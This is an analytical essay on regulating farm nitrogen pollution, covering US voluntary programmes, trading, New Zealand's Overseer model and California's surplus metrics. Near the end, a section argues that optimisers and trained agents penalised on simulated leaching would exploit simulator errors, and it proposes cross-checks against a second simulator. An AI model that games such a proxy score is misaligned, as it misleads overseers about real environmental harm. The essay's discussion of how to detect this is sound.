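Wastewater plants, which have permits, account for 64% of the nitrogen reduction, or about 28 million pounds, compared with 16 million from farms, city runoff and all other sources combined. Between 2020 and 2025, however, the largest cuts came from sources such as farms and stormwater. The jurisdictions are now to keep working towards the old targets until 2030 and to meet revised ones by 2040.

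The nitrogen percentage is uncertain. For 2024, Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) reported 59%, while a federal progress report from the Chesapeake Bay Program gave 52%. Revisions can also change the figures when nothing has changed on the farms. The Chesapeake Bay Program lists a model update and corrections to old practice records as two major influences on its reported phosphorus progress.

Monitoring and the model both show less pollution entering the Bay. The Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay Water Quality Shows Mixed Results* (2025) reports measured declines in nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment. But the Bay's water quality has hardly improved. In 2021–2023 the Bay met only 29.4% of its standards for oxygen, clarity and algae, slightly less than before, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025).

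The 57% and the 29.4% measure different things, so some gap between them is expected. Part of the Bay can improve considerably and still fail its standard, and stored nitrogen keeps arriving for years. The practices may also remove less nitrogen than the model assumes. The gap would eventually close with time in the first two cases, but not in the third. A single good year is not enough to show which explanation is right. The Bay's low-oxygen zone in 2026 was among the smallest on record, but the Chesapeake Bay Foundation's *Drought Contributes to Smaller Chesapeake Bay Dead Zone* (2026) attributes this partly to drought.

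### Why counting practices overstates results

Programmes often report hectares enrolled or dollars spent because these are easy to count. Some of that money pays farmers for what they would have done anyway. Economists use the term "additionality" for the change that the payments caused.

Suppose a programme offers $30 per hectare to any farmer who applies no more than 144 kg of nitrogen on the invented field. Ten one-hectare farms sign up, but four of them were already applying 144 kg. The programme would report a cut of 117 kg in leaching at $2.57 per kilogram. The true cut, from the other six farms, is 70 kg, or 60% of the reported figure, at $4.29 per kilogram. The programme is still worth having because each kilogram leached does $5 of damage.

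Measuring additionality on real farms requires an estimate of what the paid farmers would have done without the money, usually based on similar farmers who were not paid. Enrolment figures don't provide that estimate. In *Secretary Naig Announces Record Cover Crop Cost-Share Signup* (2026), the Iowa Department of Agriculture and Land Stewardship announced that state-subsidised cover crops upstream of Des Moines had risen from 109,000 acres to more than 300,000, and described this as nearly tripling cover crop acres. But the figures count only subsidised acres, and some of the newly enrolled fields may have been among the 3.7 million acres of cover crops that Iowa farmers were already growing in 2022. Indiana tries to avoid this problem by aiming its cover-crop discount at first-time users and its free soil tests mainly at land that nobody has tested for at least three years.

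Spending is no better as a measure. Iowa's largest conservation expense is rent for land that farmers take out of production under the federal Conservation Reserve Program. Those annual payments rose by 90%, from $213 million in 2012 to $404 million in 2023. But the average rent rose from $132 to $238 per acre, so the money paid for only about 5% more land.

Practices also work better in some places than others, and a flat payment attracts the fields where they cost least. For example, a practice might cost $10 per hectare on one field and prevent 2 kg of leaching, but cost $25 on another and prevent 12 kg. If the programme pays $20 per hectare, a profit-maximising optimiser will enrol only the first field.

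The assumed effect of a practice may also be too high. Iowa credits a rye cover crop with cutting nitrogen loss by 28%, a figure based on research trials, but a thin crop that a busy farmer sows late will take up less nitrogen. In *If the Iowa Nutrient Reduction Strategy had a United Way style progress*, Prairie Rivers of Iowa calls such modelled benefits best-case scenarios and points to phosphorus, where the model predicts a large reduction but the rivers show no clear trend.

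All these errors are hard to catch because results take years to appear. Iowa State University expects a change to become measurable within ten years at the edge of a field, but only after 10 to 20 years in a large catchment and more than 20 for the whole state. By that standard, nobody could judge a statewide strategy from 2013 before 2033, two years before its deadline. More monitoring would help, but Koons reports that in 2023 Iowa's legislature redirected funding from a river sensor network that costs about $600,000 a year. The network's annual cost is roughly a thousandth of what the state's conservation programmes and their participants spend.

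### The case for voluntary programmes

The best evidence for the voluntary approach is the 28% fall in nitrogen reaching the Gulf, which happened without federal limits on fields. EPA's *Task Force Reports Progress Toward Pollution Reduction Goals for Gulf of America* (2026) credits state-led actions. Courtney Briggs of the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farm lobby, told RFD-TV that the basin could never have met the goal without farmers. Preliminary data that Illinois presented to the task force support her. The state's average nitrate load for 2020–2024 was 19% below the baseline, although its rivers carried 2% more water. Pennsylvania's governor says his state cut nitrogen to the Chesapeake ten times as much in the past five years as in the decade before.

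These declines are probably real, but it is much less clear that voluntary programmes caused them. Agri-Pulse, a farm news service, reports that current data cannot show how much of the yearly change in the Mississippi comes from farm practices. Trevor Sample, who coordinates the Illinois strategy, told the service that crops such as maize hybrids now use nutrients more efficiently. Farmers would buy better hybrids without any conservation programme. The basin's flow-adjusted nitrogen load in 2025 was the highest since 2020, and it must fall by roughly another quarter to meet the 2035 goal.

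Voluntary programmes also have a political advantage, because farmers who choose a practice have less reason to fight it. Denmark's compulsory limits provoked a revolt that ended them. But farmers who think they already do enough have little reason to volunteer. In Iowa surveys from 2015 to 2019, between 57% and 66% of farmers in each region said their nutrient management was sufficient to prevent losses.

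Voluntary adoption of wetlands in Iowa has fallen far short of what the state's strategy requires. The strategy relies on wetlands for about half of the total reduction, which would take 4,000 to 7,000 wetlands treating 4 to 7 million acres. By 2022 they treated about 147,000 acres, or 2 to 4% of that. Farmers' reluctance is one reason, and federal rules are another. Many of the best sites are former wetlands that farmers turned into ditches, which federal rules now protect as streams. Building a wetland there can require a permit and compensation work that doubles the cost, even though the fields that drain nitrate into the same ditch need no permit.

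### Why trading stayed small

Water-quality trading is meant to connect the two halves of the Clean Water Act. A sewage works that must cut its nitrogen pays farmers to make the cut instead, and counts it towards its own limit. On the invented field, cutting nitrogen from 180 to 144 kg prevents leaching at a cost of $2.22 per kilogram. If an upgrade at the sewage works cost $10 per kilogram, both sides could gain from a trade.

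Uncertainty cancels much of that gain. The sewage works can meter its own discharge, but it has to estimate how much the farm prevented. Regulators therefore often require it to buy more than one kilogram of reductions for each kilogram it needs. A two-for-one requirement doubles the cost to $4.44, not including the cost of finding farmers, writing contracts and inspecting fields. The sewage works also risks breaching its permit if a farmer drops out.

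Trading also needs buyers, and few plants in Iowa have a reason to buy because the state sets a plant's limit after the upgrade, at a level the plant has already shown it can meet. The Nutrient Reduction Exchange, which Iowa set up in 2019, is a voluntary register. Nine cities have signed agreements under it, mainly so that the state will recognise their spending on farm practices if they face stricter limits later.

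Even an active market in nitrogen reductions would have done little for Iowa's rivers. In 2023 the state's permitted plants discharged 5,871 tons more nitrogen than their combined goal. If they had paid farmers to cut one ton for each excess ton, nitrogen from fields and other nonpoint sources would have fallen by about 2%.

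## What happens when a model replaces the measurement?

Iowa and the Chesapeake states use models to estimate progress across a whole state or catchment. New Zealand went further and used a model called Overseer to decide how much nitrogen each farm could legally lose. Overseer dates from the 1980s, when it helped farmers and their advisers plan fertiliser use. A farmer enters stock numbers, fertiliser, feed and production, and Overseer combines them with stored data on climate and soil to estimate how much of each nutrient leaves the farm.

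Regional councils began writing these estimates into their water rules in about 2005, according to the Ministry for the Environment and Ministry for Primary Industries' *Government response to the findings of the Overseer peer review report* (2021). Some councils set an absolute limit, such as 30 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year. Others required a percentage cut from the farm's earlier estimate, or capped the total for a catchment and let farms trade under the cap. More than half of the councils used Overseer in some form.

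They had little else to use. Williams (2013) reports that a review for the arable industry judged Overseer the best tool available for estimating nitrate leaching across New Zealand's varied farms, though that does not mean its estimates were accurate.

### What the reviewers found

In 2018 the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, an independent watchdog, concluded that it was hard to tell whether Overseer's estimates were accurate. Part of the software was closed to outsiders, and a stocktake by the Ministry for Primary Industries found reviews of only 10 of the 41 sub-models. The government appointed a Science Advisory Panel of eight scientists to examine the whole model. In its *Overseer whole-model review*, published in 2021, the panel said it had no confidence that Overseer could show whether a change in farm management raised or lowered nutrient losses, or by how much. Four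 of the faults it found matter most here.

Overseer estimated nitrogen loss in monthly steps using 30-year average weather, which smooths out individual storms. A storm soon after spreading can wash out a large share of the fertiliser, but the model gave the same estimate for a farmer who spread just before heavy rain and one who waited a week.

Overseer treated the top 60 cm of soil as a single uniform layer. In real soils, dense layers slow the water, and deep roots can recover nitrate that the model had already counted as lost.

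The model focused on nitrate that sinks through the soil and did not adequately capture nitrogen in surface runoff. A farm on steep land could therefore get a low estimate while losing a lot of nitrogen to the nearest stream.

Overseer did not enforce a mass balance for nitrogen. It used correction terms, including one called a "balancing error", to make its totals agree. The panel did not accept this as a true balance, because nitrogen missing from the model's accounting may have leached.

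The panel examined how the model works but did not compare its estimates with measured leaching, arguing that such a comparison is useful only if the model's structure is sound. That is debatable, since a crude model can predict well on the kinds of farm its developers tuned it for. The two ministries note that Overseer agreed fairly well with measured nitrate leaching in farm experiments when researchers gave it actual climate and drainage data. So the review is strong evidence that Overseer could be badly wrong, but it does not show how wrong it usually was.

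### Gaming, ownership and the government's response

The Commissioner had also worried that farmers could game the model, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Overseer oversight found wanting*. Farmers supply many of the inputs, so they could report an uncertain figure in their favour, or choose changes that reduce the estimate more than the actual nitrogen loss. The article gives no examples, and it is unclear how often this happened.

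The country's two main fertiliser makers, Ballance and Ravensdown, held a third of the model's intellectual property through a company they owned equally, according to the Commissioner. The Ministry for Primary Industries and AgResearch, a research institute, held the rest. The manufacturers stood to lose sales if Overseer attributed more leaching to fertiliser. None of the reviewers accused them of influencing the estimates, but outsiders could not inspect all of the code to check. The Commissioner suggested that the government buy out the manufacturers.

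The government kept Overseer running because many regional plans and permits legally depended on it. It told councils to treat the estimates as coarse and to use other evidence where they could. It also promised one or more replacements within a year. The options were a risk index, a redeveloped Overseer, tighter limits on practices and inputs, or a new approach such as near-real-time water monitoring. The Commissioner thought it risky to ask farmers and the public to accept decisions based partly on unreliable numbers.

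### The defence of Overseer

Several scientists argued that Overseer was still useful for farm planning. In the Science Media Centre's *How can we better monitor farm nutrients and pollution?*, Scott Larned of the water research institute NIWA agreed that it was unsuitable for setting limits or proving compliance, but thought it could still help farmers manage nitrogen. John Roche, the science adviser at the Ministry for Primary Industries, saw no tension between the two uses because farmers and councils both want clean water. His ministry part-owns the model, and his argument overlooks that a farmer whose permit depends on the estimate has a reason to want it low.

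The planning defence is only partly convincing. If Overseer cannot show whether a change raises or lowers losses, it is a poor guide for a farmer who wants to reduce them. But farmers can weigh the estimate against what they know about their own land, and they have no reason to manipulate an estimate meant for their own planning. They can also use the model to plan fertiliser use without relying on its leaching figure. Louis Schipper of the University of Waikato warned that without such a tool, regulators might limit inputs instead and leave farmers less flexibility.

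Overseer Limited, the non-profit company that runs the model, answered the panel's criticisms with new tests, which Bruwer (2024) describes on its behalf in *Overseer Model Science Review and the Development Program*. The company's scientists and outside partners replaced the average weather with 30 years of daily weather and found no statistically significant difference in the results. They also tested a version with several soil layers. It differed most from the existing model on poorly drained soils, but both matched the available field data about equally well. In December 2022, the company added a deeper soil layer for plants with long roots. Bruwer's list of main tasks includes neither overland flow nor the mass balance.

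The weather test supports using Overseer to estimate long-term averages, but not to judge when to spread. Two farmers who always follow the same calendar may have similar average losses under either kind of weather data. But an optimiser that chooses spreading dates from the forecast needs a model that responds to individual storms.

Bruwer also reports that Overseer's fit to field measurements was "very good" for pasture and "satisfactory" to "good" for crops. One of the three indicators behind these ratings is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

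efficiency = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences between the measurements and their average)

A perfect model has an efficiency of 1, and a model that does no better than the average of the measurements has an efficiency of 0. A model can score highly and still have the failure that worried the panel. Suppose two farms leach 20 and 80 kg per hectare, then change their practices and leach 15 and 70 kg. A model that puts them at 22 and 78 kg before the change and 24 and 82 kg after it has an efficiency of 0.93, yet it shows leaching rising on both farms when it fell. The model scores well because it captures the difference between the two farms, which is much larger than the effect of the new practices.

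### When the software changed the law

Horizons, the regional council for Manawatū-Whanganui, set its leaching limits using an old version of Overseer. According to its *Plan Change 2* (2026), later versions gave higher estimates, sometimes far higher, for farms where nothing had changed. Federated Farmers (2026), the main farm lobby, blames a 2015 update for pushing the estimates for 167 dairy farms over the limit.

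The Environment Court (2025) gives a broader explanation. The plan's wording made it nearly impossible to approve a farm above the limit, and in 2017 the court ruled that the council had been applying the plan wrongly. The council then largely stopped issuing permits to such farms. It estimates that about 235 of some 440 intensive farms now operate without a permit, so the strict rule has left more than half of them effectively unregulated.

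The updates were more disruptive because the rule was a limit rather than a charge. Suppose an update raises a farm's estimate from 28 to 40 kg per hectare. Under a limit of 30 kg, the farm is immediately in breach. Under a charge of $5 per kilogram, its bill rises by $60 per hectare, which is unfair but leaves the farm in business.

Horizons' solution was to use reference files, which describe farms with fixed inputs. Each new version of Overseer recalculates these files, and the limits change with the results. The court had asked for an independent expert to review this method. Jean-Paul Tavernet reviewed it in a report published by Overseer Limited itself, and the court accepted his conclusion that the method would work (Environment Court (2026)). Reference files should stop software updates from making farms illegal, but they cannot show whether a limit of 30 kg corresponds to 30 kg of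 real nitrate.

The court also approved another way for existing farms to get a permit. Most could qualify by cutting their estimated leaching by at least 20% from a 2012/13 baseline, and vegetable growers by 35%. Using a percentage is meant to cancel out the model's errors. If Overseer's estimates are 30% too high in both years, the percentage cut is still right. But this works only if the error stays the same when the farm changes, and the panel had warned against assuming that relative estimates are reliable.

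In Waikato, the court reached a similar result two days earlier. The Environment Court's *Decision [2026] NZEnvC 130* (2026) calls Overseer the most appropriate available tool for monitoring changes in nitrogen loss risk on higher-risk dairy farms, and requires those farms to use it. The court declined to approve a simpler measure, the purchased nitrogen surplus, as a supporting tool. Overseer remained in use five years after the panel's report largely because the court considered the alternatives worse or insufficiently tested.

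Ministers then announced, in the New Zealand Government's *Certainty for Waikato and Manawatū-Whanganui farmers* (2026), published on 19 August, that they planned to amend bills before Parliament. The prescribed nitrogen cuts in Manawatū-Whanganui would no longer apply, and the restrictive parts of the Waikato plan would not take effect during the move to a new planning system. HortNZ's *Freshwater changes provide growers with greater certainty* (2026) adds that growers in Manawatū-Whanganui would not need Overseer for the new type of permit, but would still have to show how they apply good management practices. The Waikato requirements would be deferred until the end of 2032. These changes bring both regions closer to the American approach of counting practices, with its weaknesses.

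### How accurate must a model be to beat a uniform charge?

A regulator who distrusts a model can charge every farm the same amount per kilogram of nitrogen applied. This ignores differences between fields, but it needs only an estimate of average leaching. Two invented fields show how good a model has to be before it improves on that. Both have the same yield curve, prices and damage of $5 per kilogram as before, but one is sandy and the other is clay:

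sandy field: leaching = 10 + 0.002N² kg/ha

clay field: leaching = 10 + 0.0005N² kg/ha

Leaving out constants, a field's net benefit to society is 7.2N − 0.02N² minus the damage from its nitrogen leaching. This is 7.2N − 0.03N² for the sandy field, highest at 120 kg of nitrogen, and 7.2N − 0.0225N² for the clay field, highest at 160 kg. A farmer who pays a charge of t dollars per kilogram of nitrogen will apply (7.2 − t) ÷ 0.04 kilograms.

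| Charge per kg of nitrogen | Nitrogen, sandy (kg/ha) | Nitrogen, clay (kg/ha) | Total leaching (kg) | Combined net benefit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 180 | 101 | 891 |
| $1.71 on both fields | 137 | 137 | 67 | 987 |
| $2.40 on sand, $0.80 on clay | 120 | 160 | 62 | 1,008 |
| The same charges on the wrong fields | 160 | 120 | 78 | 924 |

The uniform charge brings $96 of the $117 that perfect information could bring. A model that ranks the fields correctly adds the other $21, but a model that swaps them loses $63 compared with the uniform charge. If p is the probability of a correct ranking, the model is worth using when

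1,008p + 924(1 − p) > 987

which means that p must be above about 0.755. The model has to rank the pair correctly about three times in four. A coin toss would be worse than ignoring the soil altogether.

The threshold depends little on the numbers chosen here. The cost of a wrong nitrogen rate grows with the square of the error. Under the uniform charge, each field is about 20 kg away from its best rate. Under the swapped charges, each is about 40 kg away, so the error costs four times as much. Compared with the uniform charge, a wrong ranking therefore loses about three times as much as a correct one gains.

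A regulator who knew how often the model was right could do better by trusting it only partly. If the model is right three times in four, the best charges are $2.08 for the field it ranks as leakier and $1.29 for the other. The expected benefit is then $992, which is $5 more than with the uniform charge. But the regulator would need measurements to find out how often the model is right, and it adopted the model because measurements were scarce.

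An error in the overall level of leaching does less harm than ranking the fields wrongly. If the model ranked both fields correctly but estimated twice the leaching that nitrogen actually causes on each, charges based on its estimates would bring $975. A uniform charge based on the same estimates would bring $951.

Overseer may well pass this test when comparing sand with clay. Bruwer reports that soil type and rainfall affect its leaching estimates more than any other farm characteristic. But a soil map can also distinguish sand from clay, and the Dutch levy gave dry sand a smaller allowance without modelling each farm. A detailed farm model is worth using if it can also rank two fields that have the same soil but different management, and the panel had no confidence that Overseer could do this.

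### When an optimiser is penalised on simulated leaching

The same problem arises when a developer penalises a farm optimiser based on the leaching a crop simulator calculates. A farmer using Overseer might compare a handful of plans, but an optimiser may compare thousands and keep the one with the best score, so it is likely to choose a plan that the simulator gets wrong.

Suppose 100 plans are equally profitable and each would really leach 40 kg per hectare. The simulator's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 kg. On average, the lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 15 kg. The optimiser will choose that plan and appear to have cut leaching by more than 60%, although real leaching has not changed. Real plans resemble one another, so their errors are partly shared and the effect would be smaller. But the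 effect grows with the number of plans the optimiser tries, so a more thorough search makes the estimate for the chosen plan less trustworthy.

Errors that are always in the same direction are worse. Suppose a simulator leaves out overland flow, as Overseer did, and is used on a sloping field. One plan loses 30 kg of nitrogen to leaching and 2 kg to runoff, while another loses 20 kg to each. With a penalty of $5 per kilogram of simulated leaching, the second plan scores $50 better. If nitrogen does $5 of damage per kilogram by either route, the second plan does $40 more harm. If the plans were otherwise equal, the optimiser would always choose the second, and a higher penalty would strengthen that preference.

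The simulators used to train agents avoid some of Overseer's faults. DSSAT works in daily steps, so an agent trained in it with realistic weather can learn not to spread before a storm. But a better structure does not guarantee accurate leaching figures, and there is little direct evidence of how accurate those figures are. According to the two ministries, the panel considered it extremely difficult to compare a large farm model with field measurements, and noted that researchers seldom try. Overseer's developers had no suitable field data for deep-rooted crops, so they used another simulator, APSIM, as the benchmark. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with a measurement. Some simulated figures also look doubtful, such as the near-zero leaching in the DSSAT experiment for Iowa.

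A simulator that matches measurements on ordinary farms may still fail on an optimiser's plans. Field trials mostly cover common practices, such as one to three doses of fertiliser, while some trained agents apply many small doses. Accuracy on the common practices is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual ones. None of the experiments with trained agents compared an agent's simulated leaching with leaching in a real field, so nobody has yet observed an agent exploiting this kind of error. Such exploitation remains an inference, though a fairly safe one, because it requires only a simulator with errors and an optimiser that searches widely.

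Developers can partly check for the problem by running the chosen plan in a second simulator. In the example with 100 plans, a second simulator with independent errors would put the winning plan at about 40 kg on average, which would expose the false saving. The check fails when both simulators leave out the same process. If neither includes overland flow, both will rate the second plan for the sloping field as cleaner.

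## What can be monitored on a farm, and how far can the figures be trusted?

A second simulator can expose some false savings, but only data from the farm can show what happened to its nitrogen. California collects such data through its Irrigated Lands Regulatory Program, which covers over 29,000 farm operations and more than six million acres (2.4 million hectares). In 2018 the State Water Resources Control Board told its nine regional boards to make growers report, with a few exceptions, how much nitrogen they apply and how much leaves in the harvest.

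In 2021 the Central Coast board went further and set limits on both fertiliser and discharge, according to the State Water Resources Control Board's *Irrigated Lands Regulatory Program*. After petitions against the new rules, the State Board sent the rules back in 2023, partly because it had not found a metric that linked farm practices directly enough to nitrate in groundwater. It then asked the Second Statewide Agricultural Expert Panel, made up of eight University of California researchers and farm advisers, which figures a regulator could use. The panel reported in June 2026. The figures below are converted from California's pounds per acre to kilograms per hectare.

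### From the dealer to the well

A regulator could measure nitrogen at six points between the fertiliser dealer and a neighbour's well.

| Point | Cost | Main source of error | Delay | Traceable to one farm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Low | Stocks, exports and non-farm use | Months to years | Only if dealers name the buyer |
| Application | Low | False or careless reports; manure and compost | Up to a year | Yes |
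| Harvest | Low | Reported yield; nitrogen content of the crop | Up to a year | Yes |
| Soil nitrate | Moderate | Changes within weeks and across the field | Days | Yes |
| Leachate | High | Few sampling points per field | Weeks to months | Usually |
| Well or river | Low per sample | Mixes water from many farms and years | Years to decades | Rarely |

**Purchase.** The state's agriculture department collects figures on fertiliser sales, and the panel compared them with what growers reported. Growers in the Central Valley and on the Central Coast reported using about 300,000 US tons of fertiliser nitrogen in 2022. The panel assumed that these growers farmed two-thirds of the state's irrigated land and that other farmers applied nitrogen at a similar rate, which gives 450,000 tons for all farms. Adding lawns and ornamental plants brings the total to about 560,000 tons, but dealers sold 700,000.

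The missing 140,000 tons could reflect underreporting, but much of the gap comes from the two-thirds figure. The land in the panel's calculation is only 58% of the 8.16 million irrigated acres in a census figure the panel cites elsewhere. Using 58% raises estimated use to about 620,000 tons and shrinks the gap to 11% of sales. Stocks and exports could explain the rest, since sales rose by 135,000 tons the following year. This check could reveal massive underreporting but is too coarse to detect a shortfall of 10%.

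Farm Progress (2013) reported that sales are not an accurate guide to how much fertiliser farmers apply. Sales data can also be slow to appear. Butler (2023) shows in *AAPFCO Processing Methods Comparison* that national data on fertiliser sales by county still ended in 2016. A statewide total also cannot show what one farm bought, as Danish dealers' reports do. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argues in *The Nitrogen Pollution Crisis* (2026) that fertiliser companies and retailers should share responsibility for over-application.

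Growers calculate how much nitrogen they apply by adding up the amounts in synthetic fertiliser, organic fertiliser, compost and irrigation water. Synthetic fertiliser is the easiest to verify because it has a labelled nitrogen content and a purchase invoice. Irrigation water can also contain a lot of nitrogen. CRLA's *Agricultural Expert Panel Draft Report Comment Executive Summary* (2026), a letter from community advocates, reports that household wells on the Central Coast average about 20 mg of nitrate per litre. If that figure is for nitrogen alone, as the legal limit of 10 mg is, 300 mm of such water adds 60 kg of nitrogen per hectare. The Agricultural Expert Panel wants growers to count this nitrogen only up to the volume of water the crop uses. Otherwise the rules would discourage them from using nitrate in groundwater in place of fertiliser.

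**Harvest.** Growers estimate the nitrogen removed at harvest by multiplying their yield by a coefficient for the crop's nitrogen content. UC Davis measured the nitrogen in samples of about 33 crops from growers and packers, in a project published by CDFA, the state's agriculture department. Coefficients now exist for crops on 99% of the irrigated land in the Central Valley and about 95% of the cropland on the Central Coast, but not for many nursery plants and niche crops. Small errors matter here, as they did in the Dutch accounts. If a field receives 200 kg of nitrogen and the harvest removes 150 kg, a coefficient that is 10% too high reduces the calculated surplus from 50 to 35 kg.

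The panel recommends testing soil for nitrate before fertilising, so that growers can subtract what is already there from the nitrogen they apply. This is good advice, but the test result is weak evidence for a regulator because microbes, roots and water soon change the amount of nitrate in the soil.

**Leachate.** Researchers can measure nitrate below the roots with soil cores or lysimeters, which collect water as it drains through the soil. CRLA wants the state to use such measurements to check the reported figures. USDA (2024) describes a programme in which Central Valley growers' coalitions assess leaching under different irrigation and fertiliser practices. The programme could improve the models, but it would not give each farm its own measurement. Direct measurement is more practical where pipes or sealed floors collect the drainage, as in some nurseries. The panel thinks measuring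 nitrate there may be easier and more accurate than calculating a surplus.

**Well or river.** Wells measure the harm most directly, but with a long delay. The panel cites research that linked nitrate in Central Valley groundwater in the 2000s more strongly to land use in the mid-1970s than in 1990. The panel would still use wells over 10 to 20 years to check reported surpluses. Wells also mix nitrate from many sources. Hooker's *Water board order puts ag communities at center of nitrate cleanup* describes an order for the area around Modesto that covers farms, dairies and cities together. The order promises rural households continued help with drinking water during a cleanup that will take decades.

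### Applied minus removed, or applied over removed?

California writes nitrogen applied as A and nitrogen removed as R. The difference, A−R, is the nitrogen surplus. The ratio, A/R, shows how many kilograms a grower applies for each kilogram that leaves in the harvest or, in orchards and vineyards, goes into permanent wood. In 2014 the state's first expert panel chose A/R as its main metric. The second panel prefers A−R for estimating discharge and keeps A/R for judging performance. Three invented farms show why:

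| Farm | A (kg/ha a year) | R (kg/ha a year) | A−R (kg/ha) | A/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crop a year | 120 | 100 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Three vegetable crops a year | 360 | 300 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Vineyard | 40 | 20 | 20 | 2.0 |

The vegetable farm uses nitrogen as efficiently as the single-crop farm but leaves three times as much behind. The vineyard has the worst A/R ratio and one of the two smallest surpluses. A limit on A/R would therefore penalise the vineyard but not the vegetable farm. The ratio is still useful to a grower who wants to know whether neighbours with the same crop waste less.

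The panel suggests that the surplus should eventually fall to about 35 kg per hectare in the Central Valley and 56 kg on the Central Coast, where rain dilutes the nitrate more. The Central Valley figure corresponds to about 350 mm of water a year draining below the roots at the legal limit of 10 mg per litre. The invented maize field's surplus of about 49 kg at the economic optimum rate would exceed the Central Valley benchmark. Cutting nitrogen from 180 to about 165 kg would meet the benchmark and reduce leaching from 42 to 37 kg, at a cost of about $4 per hectare.

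A−R is only an estimate of the nitrogen that could leach. It leaves out gas losses and changes in the nitrogen stored in the soil, and it reflects badly timed applications only if the harvest suffers. The Central Valley therefore also uses the soil and water model SWAT. For each field, the software finds the existing simulation that best matches the grower's figures, soil and climate. The panel considers this approach practical but uncertain, and some of the model's settings rest on expert opinion. CRLA objects that the field data behind the model are not public, so outsiders cannot rerun it. Critics in New Zealand made a similar complaint about Overseer.

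### Averages, targets and limits

The panel would enforce A−R only as a three-year rolling average. A flood, a pest or a low market price can leave a crop unharvested, which produces a large surplus even on a careful farm. Drinking-water wells also mix water whose ages typically span at least four years, so a single year's surplus matters less than the average.

Averaging slows enforcement a little. If the limit is 60 kg and a field's surplus rises from 50 to 80 kg, the three-year average reaches 60 in the first year and exceeds the limit only in the second. An optimiser could also stay within the average while using more nitrogen in years when crop prices are high. This would do little extra harm to a well that mixes water from several years, unless the high-price year was also wet.

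The panel distinguishes targets from limits. A grower who misses a target may face extra training or reporting, while one who exceeds a limit can face a fine. The panel wants regional boards to decide whether to use limits, and suggests starting with limits that all growers could meet within three to five years. On the Central Coast, that could mean a limit of 560 kg per hectare, which at least 80% of growers already meet. That limit is ten times the region's benchmark for safe groundwater. The panel would use stricter values only as targets, because farms that grow two or three vegetable crops a year would struggle to reach them with current methods.

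The appendix for dissenting opinions in the panel's report lists none, but groups outside the panel objected. CRLA argues that the panel strayed from science into policy when it advised against requiring limits statewide, and that state policy requires a schedule with a final deadline. It also points out that some Central Valley growers had surpluses of about 500 kg per hectare despite the targets that have applied there since 2023. In a letter calling for enforceable limits, NRDC (2026) adds that the current rules put farmers who invest in cleaner practices at a disadvantage. Farm groups were also unhappy with the draft, and the California Farm Bureau joined two letters raising concerns, according to its *State Water Board's Second Statewide Agricultural Expert Panel Releases Final Panel Report* (2026).

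A few extreme surpluses do not prove that targets fail, since the targets are recent and most growers may have improved. But the panel gives no evidence that targets work without accompanying limits. Even its suggested starting limit for the Central Coast would allow a surplus of 500 kg.

### Who checks the figures?

Central Valley growers report to coalitions of farmers, which remove names and field sizes before they publish the data or pass it to the regional board. The board can audit the coalitions, and state rules direct it to spot-check whether they copied growers' figures and calculated A−R and A/R correctly. These checks would catch a coalition's typing error but not a grower who reported 150 kg of nitrogen after applying 200.

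The panel says it is "fundamentally concerned" about independent verification but does not know the process well enough to propose a solution. It recommends standard records, such as invoices that officials can trace to a field. It also recommends that audits carry no penalties in the first two or three years, when honest mistakes are common. It leaves the water boards to decide how much auditing to do.

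Some of the published figures are hard to believe. In the Kern coalition's report for 2023, about 1,300 of some 5,200 fields had a surplus of zero or less and another 600 had an exceedingly low one, together more than a third of the fields. There can be innocent reasons. *Adoption patterns of on-farm nutrient management practices and nitrogen application rates* (2025) analyses four years of data from the Kings River area and finds an average surplus of 73 kg per hectare for walnuts but −476 kg for alfalfa. Alfalfa takes nitrogen from the air, which A does not include. A crop can also draw on nitrogen stored in the soil, but not indefinitely, so a negative three-year average for a crop that does not fix nitrogen is more suspicious than one negative year. The panel wants coalitions to investigate implausibly low averages as well as high ones.

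The panel and CRLA also disagree about anonymity. The panel thinks publishing names could make growers report less accurately and expose them to theft or unwanted visits. CRLA replies that growers would report more carefully under their own names. On the Central Coast, the regional board receives the identity and area of each ranch, so comparing the two regions could in principle show who is right. Comparing their surpluses alone would not be enough, because the regions calculate A−R differently.

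As a compromise, the panel proposes that public data give a size category for each field instead of its exact area. Size matters because farms with more than 1,000 irrigated acres make up 7% of California's irrigated farms but have 63% of the irrigated land, so auditing these farms, about 3,200 in all, would cover most of that land.

Random audits also need large penalties to deter false reports. On the invented field, a farmer who claims to apply 144 kg but really applies 180 earns an extra $25.92 per hectare. If audits catch one such farmer in 20, the fine has to exceed $518 per hectare to outweigh the expected gain. If audits check only whether coalitions copied the figures correctly, no fine will deter the farmer from lying.

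### Limits on synthetic fertiliser alone

The Central Coast's 2021 rules also limited synthetic fertiliser for six crops. The panel finds the benefits of such limits "questionable" because the limits don't account for compost, organic fertiliser, irrigation water or the nitrogen in the harvest. It also says they would largely duplicate limits on A−R, and that extending them to other crops would take a lot of research.

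CRLA answers that the six crops account for 75% of the Central Coast's total, and that a blunt limit can still stop the most excessive applications. The 2021 rules also had a backup limit of 560 kg per hectare for each crop, and CRLA knows of no research showing that any crop needs that much.

The panel is right that a fertiliser limit is a poor measure of discharge, but the limit is redundant only if growers report their harvests honestly. A grower who removes 150 kg of nitrogen in the harvested crop and overstates the yield by 20% hides 30 kg of surplus. Overstating the yield does not help a grower meet a fertiliser limit, which officials can check against invoices. A generous fertiliser limit would therefore be a useful backup to an A−R limit, though a strict one could push growers towards manure and compost, which are harder to measure.

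### Same farms, different surpluses

Figures can differ even when they are reported honestly. *Same Farms, Different Answers* (Kerlin, 2026) describes UC Davis research on how estimates of nitrogen surplus vary with the data used. Estimates for the Central Valley use five datasets, but those for most of the United States use only one or two, the Department of Agriculture's survey and census.

California's fertiliser figures show how much the choice of source can matter. Growers' reports for 2022 imply an average of about 141 kg of fertiliser nitrogen per hectare. Dealers' sales in the state, excluding fertiliser for lawns and ornamental plants, imply 162 kg if all of it went onto the state's irrigated land. For the same harvest, using the sales figures raises the surplus by 21 kg per hectare, an increase equal to 60% of the Central Valley's benchmark. Some of the fertiliser sold may have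 left the state, so the true difference could be smaller. But a region could still pass or fail the benchmark depending on which source is used.

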